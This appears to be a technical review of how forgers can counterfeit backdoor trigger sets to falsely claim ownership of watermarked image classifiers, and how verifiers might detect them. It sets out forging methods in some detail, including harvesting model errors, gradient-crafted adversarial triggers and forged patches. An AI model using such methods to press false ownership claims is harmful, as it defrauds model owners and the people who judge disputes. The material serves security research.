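# Counterfeit trigger sets: forging ownership claims against backdoor-watermarked neural networks

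## What does a secret trigger set prove about who owns a model?

A developer adds a backdoor watermark to a neural network by training it to give a specific odd answer to each input on a secret list. The list of inputs and answers is called a *trigger set*, and each input is a *trigger*. If a copy of the network later turns up in someone else's product, the developer feeds it the triggers and checks whether it gives the odd answers. A *counterfeit trigger set* can pass the same check, but someone made or found it after training ended, without teaching the network anything. A trigger set's value as evidence of ownership depends on whether anyone can tell it from a counterfeit.

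Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in this form in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They wanted to protect good networks, which are expensive to train but which a buyer can copy at almost no cost. Trained-in answers survive further training better than a simpler safeguard, a registered fingerprint of the network's internal numbers. A thief can change those numbers by training the copy a little more, without losing the network's abilities. The method is still in use, and *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to a family of lightweight classifiers for small devices.

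An ownership dispute has three roles. The *owner* trained the model and embedded the watermark. The *forger* has the model, or can at least send it inputs, and claims to own it using evidence made afterwards. The *verifier* is a judge or other third party who tests the claims. *ROSE* (Kallas and Furon, 2022) calls the forger a "usurper" and advises the verifier to presume that every claimant is one until the evidence shows otherwise.

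### Classifiers and access to them

Most of this research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input one label from a fixed list. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, assigns one of ten labels, such as "automobile" or "frog". It uses its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, to compute a score for each label, then returns the label with the highest score. It returns one of the ten labels even for a picture of nothing in particular, and backdoor watermarks exploit this.

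People outside the developer's company who have *black-box* access to a model can only submit inputs and read the answers, as customers of an online service do. Those with *white-box* access also have the weights. (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, use "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker who knows the training data as well.) Much of the appeal of a backdoor watermark is that checking it takes only black-box access, so the owner can test a suspected copy through its public interface without a court order for the weights.

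### Training the watermark in

Adi and colleagues describe a backdoor as a set of inputs T together with a rule that gives each input in T a label different from the true one. A model has the backdoor if it mislabels at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs and departs from the chosen labels on at most a fraction ε of T.

For their experiments, they collected 100 abstract images to use as triggers and gave each a random label, such as "automobile" for a swirl of colour. They then trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, adding two triggers to every batch of 100. Each trigger therefore appeared about ten times in each of the 60 passes through the data. They did the same with CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, and in a larger run with ImageNet, which has about a thousand. For comparison, they trained unmarked models without the triggers.

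The *match rate* is the share of triggers for which a model returns the claimed label. These are the figures that Adi and colleagues report for models marked from the start of training:

| Image set | Test accuracy, unmarked | Test accuracy, marked | Match rate, unmarked | Match rate, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1.0% | 100% |
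| ImageNet | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0.0% | 100% |

The mark barely reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the marked model was slightly more accurate than the unmarked one, presumably by luck. Models marked after ordinary training also reached 100% on their triggers, but they lost the trigger responses more easily under later retraining.

A verifier cannot require a perfect score, because a thief may have altered the copy. When Adi and colleagues retrained their marked CIFAR-10 model on a different set of photographs, STL-10, the match rate fell to 72%. The verifier therefore sets an *acceptance threshold*, the minimum number of matches for a claim to succeed, and must decide how low that threshold can safely be.

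### The odds of a coincidence

The threshold rests on a calculation about chance. Take an *independent model*, one that somebody trained for the same task without using the disputed one, and test it with s triggers whose labels the owner drew at random from c classes. Each label agrees with the model's answer with probability 1/c. The number of matches M then follows a binomial distribution, the same law that governs the number of sixes in a run of dice throws:

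P(M ≥ m) = Σ C(s, j) · (1/c)^j · (1 − 1/c)^(s − j), summed over j from m to s,

where C(s, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers out of s.

With 100 triggers and 10 classes, an independent model should score about 10 matches, give or take 3. The 7 that Adi and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 is ordinary, as is the single match on CIFAR-100, where the expected number is 1. Higher scores quickly become implausible. Kallas and Furon measure this as *rarity*, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of a coincidence, so each extra bit halves that probability.

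| Matches out of 100 (10 classes) | Chance of at least that many | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.9 bits |
| 20 | 0.002 | 9.0 bits |
| 28 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 21.5 bits |
| 72 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 161.3 bits |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 332.2 bits |

A verifier who demands 20 bits, or odds of about one in a million, can accept a claim at 28 matches. The retrained model, with 72 matches, far exceeds that threshold. The list of triggers can also be short. Kallas and Furon give an approximation by which about 28 triggers are enough for 50 bits if nine in ten of them match.

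Poursiami and colleagues place the randomness in the owner's choice of labels. If the owner draws each label fairly from ten classes without regard to the model, it matches the model's output with probability 1/10, even if the model labels every abstract picture a frog. This argument is stronger than that of Adi and colleagues, whose theory assumes that the model itself labels meaningless images at random, which a real network may not do.

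They also checked the result by running 36,000 tests for each of four datasets on models that had never learned the triggers in question. With 50 triggers and 10 classes, the formula requires 11 matches to keep the false-acceptance rate under 1%, and 14 to keep it under 0.1%. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the lower threshold accepted 0.925% of the false claims, close to the predicted 0.935%, so the test works as a guard against coincidental matches.

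### The premise of independence

That calculation is valid only if whoever chose the triggers and labels did so independently of the model under test. A genuine watermark meets this condition for every model except the marked one and its copies, so a high score on a suspect model points to copying. If someone picked the triggers after studying the suspect model, the figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is meaningless.

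Suppose a claimant presents 100 triggers and the model matches all of them. The probability of this happening by coincidence is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The probability is close to 1 if the claimant trained the answers into the model, but it is also close to 1 if the claimant fitted the list to a finished model, say by writing down whatever the model answered. The match therefore effectively rules out coincidence and shows that the model and trigger set fit each other, but it gives no evidence of which came first.

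Adi and colleagues knew this, and their definition of security specifies the order of events. In the game they use to define "non-trivial ownership", the attacker has to produce a trigger set before the model exists. Someone then trains and marks a model, and the attacker wins if the trigger set verifies on it. The game doesn't cover an attacker who produces a trigger set after the model exists. To stop that attacker in practice, they separately require the owner to publish a locked record of the trigger set before anyone runs the check.

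If the threshold is low, a forger can find a passing key by trying random ones. Kallas and Furon note that if a random key passes with probability p, this takes about 1/p tries. At a threshold of 28 matches out of 100, that is roughly three million tries, which takes little computation once the forger has recorded the model's answers and only has to compare lists. At a threshold of 100 out of 100, random search is infeasible, so the forger has to fit the triggers to the model.

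Such fitting is easy with neural networks because of *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong label, often one the attacker chose. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the wanted label's score, and then adjust the image in small steps until the model gives that label. To a person, the altered image usually looks the same as the original. Vassilev and colleagues trace the gradient method for neural networks to two teams working independently in 2013, and describe versions that need only black-box access. Like a trigger, an adversarial example is an input for which the model gives a strange answer that someone chose in advance.

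Adi and colleagues considered gradient-based attacks and wrote that choosing both images and labels at random makes them "extremely hard". Kallas and Furon object that no experiment backs this up, and they seem to be right. Random choice may well stop an attacker from reconstructing the owner's triggers, but a forger doesn't need them.

### An older dispute about pictures

The problem predates watermarked networks. In the 1990s, researchers hid faint patterns in digital images so that photographers could prove authorship. Most worried that pirates would erase the patterns, but Craver, Memon and colleagues warned in *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (1997) that without standard procedures, "anyone can claim ownership of any watermarked image."

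Their attack needs only subtraction. An owner has an original picture d, adds a secret pattern w and publishes d + w. To check a claim, the verifier subtracts the claimant's original from the published picture and looks for the claimant's pattern in what remains. A pirate can invent a pattern w′, subtract it from the published picture, and present the result, F = d + w − w′, as the original. The published picture minus F leaves exactly w′, so the pirate passes the check. The owner's private original minus F leaves w′ − w, so the pirate's pattern seems to be present even in a file the pirate has never seen. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja (1998), in *Digital Image Watermarking*, work through this case and conclude that the two sides have equal evidence. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998), in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, explain that addition gives the same result in either order, so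 the published picture doesn't show which pattern was added first.

Ratakonda and colleagues also mention an attack that is closer to the situation with networks. If the check does not use an original, an attacker can look for a pattern that the image already contains and claim it as a watermark. Classifiers contain many such patterns. The marked CIFAR-10 model above, for example, mislabels about six in every hundred test photographs, and nobody planted those errors. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) applied the image researchers' term for such forgeries, *ambiguity attack*, to neural networks. It also carried over the lesson that a watermark can be impossible to remove and still fail to settle who owns the model.

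Petitcolas and colleagues thought the remedy lay outside the watermark, in timestamps and notaries. In *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works*, Adelsbach and Sadeghi (2003) report that later work on images mostly took this approach and also used cryptography. They judged that the resulting schemes still did not guarantee that the winner of a dispute was the real author. Designers of network watermarks have since turned to timestamps, notaries and cryptography too.

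A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a prescribed output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. Watermark schemes also rely on the output looking random, so that changing one pixel of an image yields an unrelated string.

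A *commitment* is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. The committer computes it from the secret and a random string, and later opens it by disclosing both. It has to be *hiding*, so that readers learn nothing about the secret until the committer opens the commitment, and *binding*, so that the committer cannot open it to a different secret.

A *digital signature* is a value computed from a message with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key. The signature therefore links the message to the holder of the key, but it does not by itself show when the holder signed. A forger can also generate a key pair as easily as an owner can.

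## How can a stolen model's own errors be passed off as a secret trigger set?

Every trained classifier makes unplanned mistakes. A forger can collect the inputs that cause these mistakes and call them triggers, or make new ones by adjusting inputs until the model errs. Neither method changes the model, so it will give the same wrong answers when a verifier tests it.

### Errors that are already there

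The CIFAR-10 model that Adi and colleagues watermarked correctly labels 93.81% of the 10,000 photographs in the standard test set, so it gets about 619 wrong. A forger can run the model on the whole set, compare its answers with the published labels and keep the mistakes. If the model labels a photograph of a cat "frog", the forger presents that photograph with the label "frog" as a secret trigger. Any 100 of the 619 mistakes form a trigger set with a match rate of 100%, and there are more than 10^117 ways to choose the 100.

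The forger needs only black-box access to the model. A public test set helps but isn't required, since a person can label fresh photographs by eye, and about 1,600 queries should turn up 100 mistakes. Less accurate models are easier to exploit. The marked CIFAR-100 model, with 73.67% accuracy, makes about 2,633 mistakes on 10,000 test images. A digit classifier with 99% accuracy makes only about 100 mistakes on the 10,000 MNIST test images, barely enough for one forged trigger set.

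In the formal procedure of Adi and colleagues, the verifier first checks that each claimed label differs from the true one. The model's own errors pass this check by definition. Apart from the commitments, a separate safeguard, the only other check is whether the model outputs the claimed labels, which the forger has already seen it do.

*Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019) points out that a trigger set proves little if an unmarked model has a high chance of giving the claimed labels. The binomial calculation puts that chance at 1/10 per trigger for ten classes. But when a forger records a model's mistakes and claims the wrong outputs as trigger labels, the chance that the same model gives those labels is 1, whether or not it is marked, because the forger chose the inputs after seeing its outputs.

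In their proof that an outsider cannot claim a model, Adi and colleagues consider an attacker who lists ordinary images with wrong labels. They assume, in the attacker's favour, that whenever the model misclassifies one of these images, it outputs the attacker's label. The attacker still fails, because an accurate model misclassifies only a small share of the list. This argument holds for a list fixed in advance, but a forger who checks the model's outputs first can keep only the images it gets wrong and use its wrong answers as the labels.

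Drawing labels fairly doesn't prevent forgery if the forger can discard the failures. Suppose the forger collects 1,000 abstract pictures and draws a random label for each one before running the model. About 100 of the labels will match the model's outputs by luck. The forger deletes the other 900 pictures and presents the remaining 100, whose labels did come from fair draws. If the threshold is 28 matches out of 100, about 280 pictures are enough. Poursiami and colleagues base their guarantee on fair draws, and it holds only if the claimant shows the verifier every draw.

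### Errors made to order

A forger who relies on found mistakes has to accept whatever pictures and labels turn up, and a cat that the model mistakes for a dog doesn't look much like a deliberate mark. With the weights in hand, the forger can choose both the pictures and the labels. Fan and colleagues did this to a model that they had first marked by the method of Adi and colleagues:

1. They picked a set of base images at random.
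2. They created a random noise pattern of the same size for each image.
3. They multiplied the noise by 0.04, to keep it too faint to see, and added it to the image.
4. They assigned each image a random label.
5. They adjusted the noise, with the model's weights frozen, until the model gave that label.

In the last step, the forger minimises *cross-entropy* by adjusting only the noise, using the gradient method for making adversarial examples. For a single image, cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label the forger wants. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

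An owner who embeds a genuine watermark minimises the same quantity as the forger, on the same kind of pairs. The difference is that the forger changes the images instead of the weights. In both cases, the model's outputs end up matching the list.

The forger also has far fewer numbers to adjust. A hundred CIFAR-sized colour images contain 307,200 pixel values, while ResNet-18, the network that Adi and colleagues used, has about 11 million weights. Fan and colleagues used no training data and needed about 100 passes over the forged images, which took 100 seconds, or 5% of the time they had spent training the model. The model gave the assigned label for every forged image, as it did for every genuine trigger.

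Kallas and Furon estimate the forger's work in a way that doesn't depend on the hardware. They allow about 100 gradient steps per image and count each step as two runs of the network. A list of 100 triggers then takes 10,000 gradient computations. Adi and colleagues trained with 60 passes through 50,000 photographs, or three million gradient computations, so by this count forging takes about a three-hundredth as much computation as training. A higher threshold requires a proportionally longer list, and the forger's work grows in proportion to the list's length, so a verifier who asks for twice as many bits of rarity only doubles the work.

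Fan and colleagues also tried to say when such forgery is possible in general. In their formal description, an ownership scheme has processes for embedding and verifying the mark, and a *fidelity* test of whether the model still performs its ordinary task as well as it should. The scheme is *invertible* if somebody can take a finished model and produce a new trigger set that passes verification, while the model still passes the fidelity test. In Proposition 1, they state that a scheme is always invertible if the outcome of the fidelity test doesn't depend on the trigger set. They prove this with the attack itself, in which the forger minimises the verification error by changing only the images and labels. The weights stay the same, so the model performs its task exactly as before.

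This argument doesn't show that forgery always works. The forger has to get the error low enough to satisfy the verifier, and the belief that this is possible rests on experience with neural networks, not on a proof for every model. The argument also assumes that the verifier will accept any pairs whose labels match the model's outputs. If the verifier requires the labels to follow from a hash of the images, the forger must meet an extra condition that gradients can't help with, and the proof doesn't cover how hard that is. For the plain scheme of Adi and colleagues, though, the conclusion seems right, and the model's recorded mistakes give a second way to reach it. As a remedy, Fan and colleagues proposed "passport" layers, which make the model's accuracy depend on the secret a claimant presents.

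One might hope that forged triggers are more fragile than trained ones, so that a little retraining would expose them. Fan and colleagues retrained their marked CIFAR-10 model for two new tasks and tested both lists again:

| New task | Genuine triggers still matched | Forged triggers still matched |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| Caltech-101 | 43.6% | 46.8% |

Both lists lost many of their matches, though the forged one kept slightly more each time. A difference of three points on a list of 100 could easily be chance, so this isn't evidence that counterfeits last longer, but it does suggest that survival under retraining won't distinguish a forged list from a genuine one. In practice the forger is also better placed than the owner, who depends on whatever remains of the original mark, because the forger can make a new list that matches perfectly within a couple of minutes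 of any change to the model.

*Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes adversarial examples as honest evidence of ownership. The owner uses the model's weights to craft images for which the model assigns a chosen probability to a chosen label, then sends them to a suspected copy in the cloud and checks for that probability. Such a precise match is good evidence that the suspect model is a copy, but poor evidence of who trained the original, because a thief with the weights can craft such images too. *SSL-WM* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022) raises the same objection to an earlier method that identifies related models using crafted inputs.

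### Forging after removing the owner's mark

If the owner's watermark is still in the model, even a perfect counterfeit only gives the forger a claim equal to the owner's. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a judge could then decide between the two claims by asking each side for an unmarked version of the model. They therefore tested a forger who removes the owner's watermark before making a counterfeit.

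They marked 55 models, using 11 published schemes on each of five image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (traffic signs) and TinyImageNet (small photographs). The forger had half of a test set and a supply of unrelated pictures. To remove the mark, the forger used *model stealing*, which meant running these images through the marked model, recording its outputs and training a new network from scratch on them. The new network learns the task, but it is not trained on the owner's triggers and may not reproduce the marked model's outputs for them. The forger then used gradient descent to make almost invisible changes to ordinary seed images until the new network gave them the chosen labels.

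Lee and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the forger's match rate was at least 20 percentage points higher than the owner's, and they excluded copies that had lost more than 5% of their accuracy. The forger succeeded on 23 of the 55 models. When the forger instead trained new triggers into the copy, the attack succeeded on 24, so training gave almost no advantage over forging.

The figure of 23 understates how well the forging worked. Many of the copies, especially on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, were excluded because stealing had reduced their accuracy too much. Ignoring accuracy, the forger leads by 20 points or more on 45 of the 55 copies. The forged triggers matched at 94% or higher on 48 of them. Against the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the forger scored 100% on all five image collections, while the owner's triggers fell to between 2% and 65%.

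Forging did badly on seven models, all marked with either the passport scheme of Fan and colleagues or a scheme that Lee and colleagues call "Exp". Exp strengthens the mark by exponentially enlarging the weights that matter most to it. The last column below gives the marked model's error rate before the theft.

| Scheme and image collection | Forger's match rate | Owner's match rate | Errors per 1,000 test images |
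|---|---|---|---|
| Exp, GTSRB | 0% | 0% | 55 |
| Exp, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0% | 285 |
| Exp, MNIST | 48% | 1% | 9 |
| Passport, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 19% | 114 |
| Passport, TinyImageNet | 0% | 60% | 397 |
| Passport, GTSRB | 48% | 34% | 57 |
| Passport, CIFAR-100 | 41% | 2% | 368 |

Three of these are failures only by comparison with the near-perfect scores elsewhere. With 100 triggers and 100 possible labels, chance would produce about one match, so 41 is far beyond coincidence. The four zeros are real failures of the gradient method. Those networks may resist forgery, or the gradients may have given poor directions and hardly changed the images. In either case, a forger could still record the network's existing mistakes and use those instead. The marked CIFAR-10 passport model gets more than one test image in nine wrong, and a copy of it probably does no better.

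Recent work supports the first half of the attack. Poursiami and colleagues trained fresh copies of their watermarked classifiers, including ordinary neural networks, using only the labels the originals returned. Across four datasets, the copies kept competitive accuracy but matched the owner's triggers only at chance level, and verification failed in every run.

Some watermarks survive model stealing. The one in *DeepTracer* (2025), which was designed to carry over into stolen copies, still matched at 95% to 100% on three image collections. The paper also reports resistance to an "ambiguity attack", in which the attacker's counterfeit reached only 11.16% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 9.79% on CIFAR-10 and 0.89% on CIFAR-100. These datasets have ten, ten and a hundred labels, so those rates are about what chance would produce.

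But the attacker in that test used a fifth of the training data to embed a counterfeit and the rest to steal the model, and the counterfeit didn't carry over. The attacker didn't freeze the finished copy and fit images to it, as Fan and colleagues had done. Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that this would have worked. One of their 11 schemes, "Entangled", also ties the mark to the ordinary task so that copies inherit it. On MNIST, the owner's triggers survived the theft with a match rate of 99.93%, but the forged ones scored 100%. A durable mark can evidently preserve the owner's evidence after a theft, but it doesn't stop a forger from producing evidence that is just as strong.

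### Forging without the weights

A forger with only query access can still record the model's existing mistakes. Crafting inputs that cause new ones is harder without gradients, but there are two ways to do it.

One way is to forge the triggers on a surrogate network. *OVLA* (2023) describes attackers who train a surrogate on a model's answers to repeated queries, then use it to recover information about the watermark. A forger can instead use the surrogate's gradients to create adversarial examples, which often, but not always, fool other networks that do the same task. The forger can then test these candidates on the real model and keep the ones that work. If only one in five works, 500 forged images yield 100 usable triggers.

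The other is to estimate the gradient through queries. The forger changes an image slightly, measures the change in the model's score for the wanted label, and repeats with other changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so testing them one at a time takes about 3,000 queries for a single step. A hundred steps on each of 100 images would take some 30 million. Better methods test many pixels at once and need far fewer queries, but they are unlikely to get near the roughly 1,600 needed to find 100 mistakes. A forger would do this mainly when the verifier's rules dictate which label each image must have.

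Genuine triggers can be abstract pictures or noise, so a forger doesn't have to keep an image looking like the original, as most attacks on classifiers must. The forger can submit random patterns to a model and record its answers. *Preventing Watermark Forging Attacks in a MLaaS Environment* (Lounici, Njeh and colleagues) extends this attack to models that don't exist yet. In its hypothetical online marketplace, companies register their models together with encrypted trigger sets. A seller may claim only models that somebody registers later, so the forger cannot copy answers from the model they will eventually claim.

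In the "label-collision" attack, the forger generates random inputs and labels them by querying a model already on the marketplace. The forger then trains their own model to give the same labels, and registers that model along with the labeled inputs. When a new model arrives, the forger claims it, hoping that it also labels the inputs the way the old one did.

Models trained on the same data agree on random inputs more often than chance would predict, which helps the forger. Lounici and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 models on the same data and found that two of them gave the same answer to a random input 34.8% of the time on average. For 50 MNIST models, the figure was 18.1%. Both figures would be 10% if the models spread their answers evenly and independently over the ten labels. A verifier might assume 10% agreement by treating the forger's labels as random, when they actually came from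 another model. If that verifier set the threshold at 28 matches out of 100, the average forged claim against an innocent CIFAR-10 model would pass.

Lounici and colleagues avoid this problem by building the measured agreement into the threshold. On CIFAR-10, this raises the threshold to about 65% for a false-claim rate of one in ten billion. The forger then needs the new model to agree much more with the old model than with the forger's own. They put the chance of this at about 2.5% per registration and call it negligible, which seems optimistic. Their condition is a gap of at least two standard deviations between the two levels of agreement, but their estimate counts only cases in which one level is at least one standard deviation above average and the other at least one below. Under their assumption that the two levels are independent and follow the same normal distribution, such a gap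 arises about 8% of the time. The gap is necessary for the attack and may not be sufficient, but a forger could also register more than once.

In the same marketplace, a counterfeit may not need errors at all. If the verifier cannot look inside the encrypted list, the forger can fill it with ordinary images and their correct labels, which any competent model will match. Lounici and colleagues give an MNIST example in which 60% of the list is ordinary digits and the rest is random. A later model would match about 66% of the list, well above the 45% threshold.

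### One pattern for every image

Many backdoor watermarks use a single pattern instead of a list of unrelated pictures. The owner trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains the pattern, such as a small square in one corner. These ownership claims look more persuasive because the verifier can test the pattern on new images.

A forger can produce such a pattern too, called a *universal adversarial patch*. The forger uses Fan and colleagues' method, but adjusts one pattern to lower the total error over many images at once. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls the patch a "ghost" backdoor, since it exists even in a model that nobody has tampered with. The review notes that whoever plants a trigger can give it any appearance, while the form of a patch depends on the model. It adds that planted triggers usually work more often, especially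 when the aim is to make the model output one particular label.

In at least one case, the counterfeit worked better than the original. Lv and colleagues tested a watermark that Wu and others had designed for encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers that other people's classifiers use as input. Any classifier built on the encoder should misclassify images that carry Wu's pattern. Lv and colleagues used gradient descent to make a counterfeit patch with the same effect. It caused errors on 92.32% of images, compared with 89.01% for the genuine pattern.

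This target was easy to hit because any wrong label counted as a match. With ten classes, nine labels would do, so the forger needed only a patch that confused the classifier. A mark that requires one specific label should be harder to imitate, as the review suggests. Even so, a forger can evidently satisfy a verifier who tests the pattern on new images, so a pattern can generalise without having been trained into the model.

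### Reusing the owner's backdoor

A patch made for an unmarked model has to exploit whatever weaknesses the model happens to have. In a marked model, the owner has created a strong weakness, the backdoor, and a forger may be able to activate it with a pattern different from the owner's trigger.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, demonstrate this for watermarks in public datasets. The owner of a dataset stamps a pattern on some of the images (a tenth in these experiments) and changes their labels to a single target label. A model trained on the data learns the backdoor, which the owner can later test for. The forger is a developer whom the owner has accused of using the data without permission. To cast doubt on the owner's pattern, the developer wants a second one that works equally well.

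The forger first separates the stamped images from the rest of the dataset. Stamped images contain unusual fine detail, which Li and colleagues detected by analysing the spatial frequencies in each picture. Their detector was 90.2% accurate for the simplest kind of stamp and over 99% for the other five. The forger runs the stamped images through the accused model to learn the target label, and trains a clean model on the remaining images. The forger then trains a small generator network for about 500 steps to turn random noise into a new pattern. This pattern should draw the same responses from the accused model as the owner's pattern does and, like the owner's, leave the clean model's answers unchanged.

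Li and colleagues tried this with six watermarking methods, two of them with two patterns each, on two image datasets and two network designs, for 32 combinations in all. The forged pattern produced the target label between 86.9% and 100% of the time. Its success rate was never more than 1.2 percentage points below the genuine pattern's, and on the model where it scored lowest, the genuine pattern scored only 81.0%. In the statistical test that a dataset owner would run with access to the model's probabilities, both patterns gave overwhelming evidence of a backdoor.

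They also state a theorem that any scheme in which the verifier looks only at a model's responses is open to forgery. This is nearly true by definition, because if two patterns produce the same responses, no test of those responses can tell them apart. The evidence that a forger can find such a pattern in practice comes from the experiments.

The measurements on clean models are less convincing. The forged pattern should have no effect on these models, and the reported effects are close to zero. But for almost every model, they are identical to two digits for the genuine pattern, the forged one, and forged patterns from generators with different training aims. Different patterns are unlikely to agree so closely. It therefore remains uncertain whether the counterfeits depend on the owner's backdoor or are ordinary universal patches that might also work on an unmarked model.

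This method also needs the stamped training images. An accused user of a public dataset has them, but someone who has stolen only a model usually doesn't. Li and colleagues add that the forgeries get worse if the detector's accuracy drops below about 80%, and that they tested only datasets with a single watermark.

A model thief could try to find a suitable pattern from the model alone. Neural Cleanse, a program for detecting backdoors, searches a network for a pattern that pushes images towards one label. When Lv and colleagues ran it on four encoders carrying their watermark, it produced patterns for three, none of which overlapped with the real mark. They count this as a success because the owner's pattern stayed secret. But a pattern that looks nothing like the owner's would still work as a counterfeit, provided that it reliably makes the model output the target label.

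## Can a verifier expose a counterfeit by testing the triggers?

An owner trains the model to give chosen answers to the triggers, while a forger crafts triggers to suit a model that is already trained. A verifier could look for traces of this difference in the trigger images, in how stable the model's answers to them are, or in how other models label them. The verifier could also demand a working model without the watermark, which only the owner should have. Any such test must accept genuine triggers, reject counterfeits, and keep working once forgers know about it.

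### Inspecting the images

According to Fan and colleagues, Adi and colleagues' scheme can deal with a rival trigger set only if its images are distinguishable from the owner's, and in practice they often aren't. Fan and colleagues deliberately kept the added noise in their own forgeries faint, so they could hardly tell the forgeries from the originals by eye, and histograms of the two sets looked the same.

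A trained detector might do better. Lee and colleagues built one to let a thief recognise the owner's test queries and answer them at random. They trained *autoencoders*, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on ordinary images. These networks rebuild unusual images less accurately, so a large error marks an image as suspicious. On an equal mixture of triggers and ordinary images, where guessing would score 50%, the detector scored at least 85% for 38 of the 55 marked models.

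But the suspicious images in this experiment were genuine triggers, so a verifier who rejected unusual images would reject many honest claims. A forger who collected the model's mistakes on ordinary photographs would probably pass, because those photographs are unaltered.

The verifier can't disqualify adversarial examples either, because some owners use them as triggers. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, start with a trained classifier and alter images along its gradient. Half of their triggers are altered images that the classifier gets wrong, and half are ones it still gets right. They then retrain the classifier until it labels all of them correctly. In one example, an unmarked network labels an altered handwritten 2 as a 9, while the marked network labels it as a 2. The mark consists of correct answers where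 other networks should make mistakes, so the rule that trigger labels must be wrong would also exclude this scheme.

Zhu, Liang and colleagues, in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, also train the classifier to give correct answers, because they found that teaching it errors makes it easier to attack. They make their triggers with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. They steer the generator towards images that clearly show, say, a church but that the classifier gets wrong, then teach the classifier the right answer. They wanted triggers that resemble ordinary data, and rejected standard adversarial examples as either detectable or fragile.

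A verifier could instead require triggers to follow a particular format. Lv and colleagues suggest restricting how owners generate trigger patterns, so that a patch made by gradient descent no longer qualifies. This should stop a forger who ignores the rule, but one who knows it can search for images that follow it and also get the required labels from the model. Lee and colleagues trained autoencoders to produce images that resembled a scheme's triggers and that the stolen model classified under a chosen label. Training took 3 to 12 minutes per label. The images closely resembled genuine triggers when those were noise patterns, but resembled them poorly when they were images with added content. Lee and colleagues used the images to erase watermarks, but a forger could present such images as triggers. A format rule therefore helps only if gradient methods have trouble satisfying it.

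### Disturbing the images

A verifier could also add noise to each trigger, compress it or shift it by a pixel, then check whether the model still gives the claimed label. Genuine triggers would plausibly do better. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Adi and colleagues, the model was trained on each trigger about 600 times. Training keeps raising the chosen label's score even after the model predicts that label, and this tends to raise the label's score on nearby images too. A simple search for an adversarial example can stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the counterfeit close to the boundary between two labels, where a small disturbance may change the label back.

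Zhu and colleagues observed the first effect when they relabelled ordinary images from one class and trained a model on them after every batch. The model gave the new label to other images that resembled the triggers and, in extreme cases, mislabelled the whole class. They also describe a scheme that moves triggers away from the boundary by training on adversarially altered versions of them.

These observations explain why the test might work, but they don't measure how well it separates genuine triggers from forged ones. The closest measurement comes from invisible image watermarks. *WMCopier* (2025) describes a test that adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to images with genuine and forged watermarks, then classes an image as forged if too few of the watermark's bits survive. The gap between genuine and forged images looked promising, but it disappeared when the genuine images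 had already received noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02. A stolen classifier may cause a similar problem, because the thief can retrain it slightly to weaken the owner's triggers, then fit new counterfeits to the altered model.

Some genuine triggers are also fragile by design. Le Merrer and colleagues choose images near the decision boundary because the answers there vary most from one model to another. A strict stability test could reject a genuine claim based on such images while accepting a forged claim based on well-chosen photographs.

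A forger can prepare for the test by continuing the gradient search well past the boundary, since triggers may be abstract pictures and the changes don't have to be faint. The forger can also apply random noise and shifts at every step and adjust the image to lower the average error over the disturbed versions. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) cites an earlier finding that adversarial examples can work even after someone photographs them, despite changes in lighting and the effects of the camera.

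The extra work would still take far less computation than training the model. Kallas and Furon estimate that a simple forgery takes about a three-hundredth of the computation needed to train the CIFAR-10 model. Using 20 disturbed versions at each step would raise that to about a fifteenth. A forger who uses images the model already misclassifies can disturb each one in advance and keep those whose wrong labels don't change. To get 100 triggers this way, the forger would need about one in six of the marked CIFAR-10 model's test-set mistakes to survive.

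Better detectors of adversarial examples might help, but *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls preventing adversarial examples that work across models an open problem. Even a perfect detector could not reliably separate genuine triggers from counterfeits, because some genuine triggers are adversarial examples and some counterfeits are unaltered photographs.

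### Comparing the answers of other models

An independent model should match an owner's random labels only at about the chance rate. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that the judge train several independent models and test the claimant's triggers on them. If all of these models would count as stolen, the judge rejects the claim.

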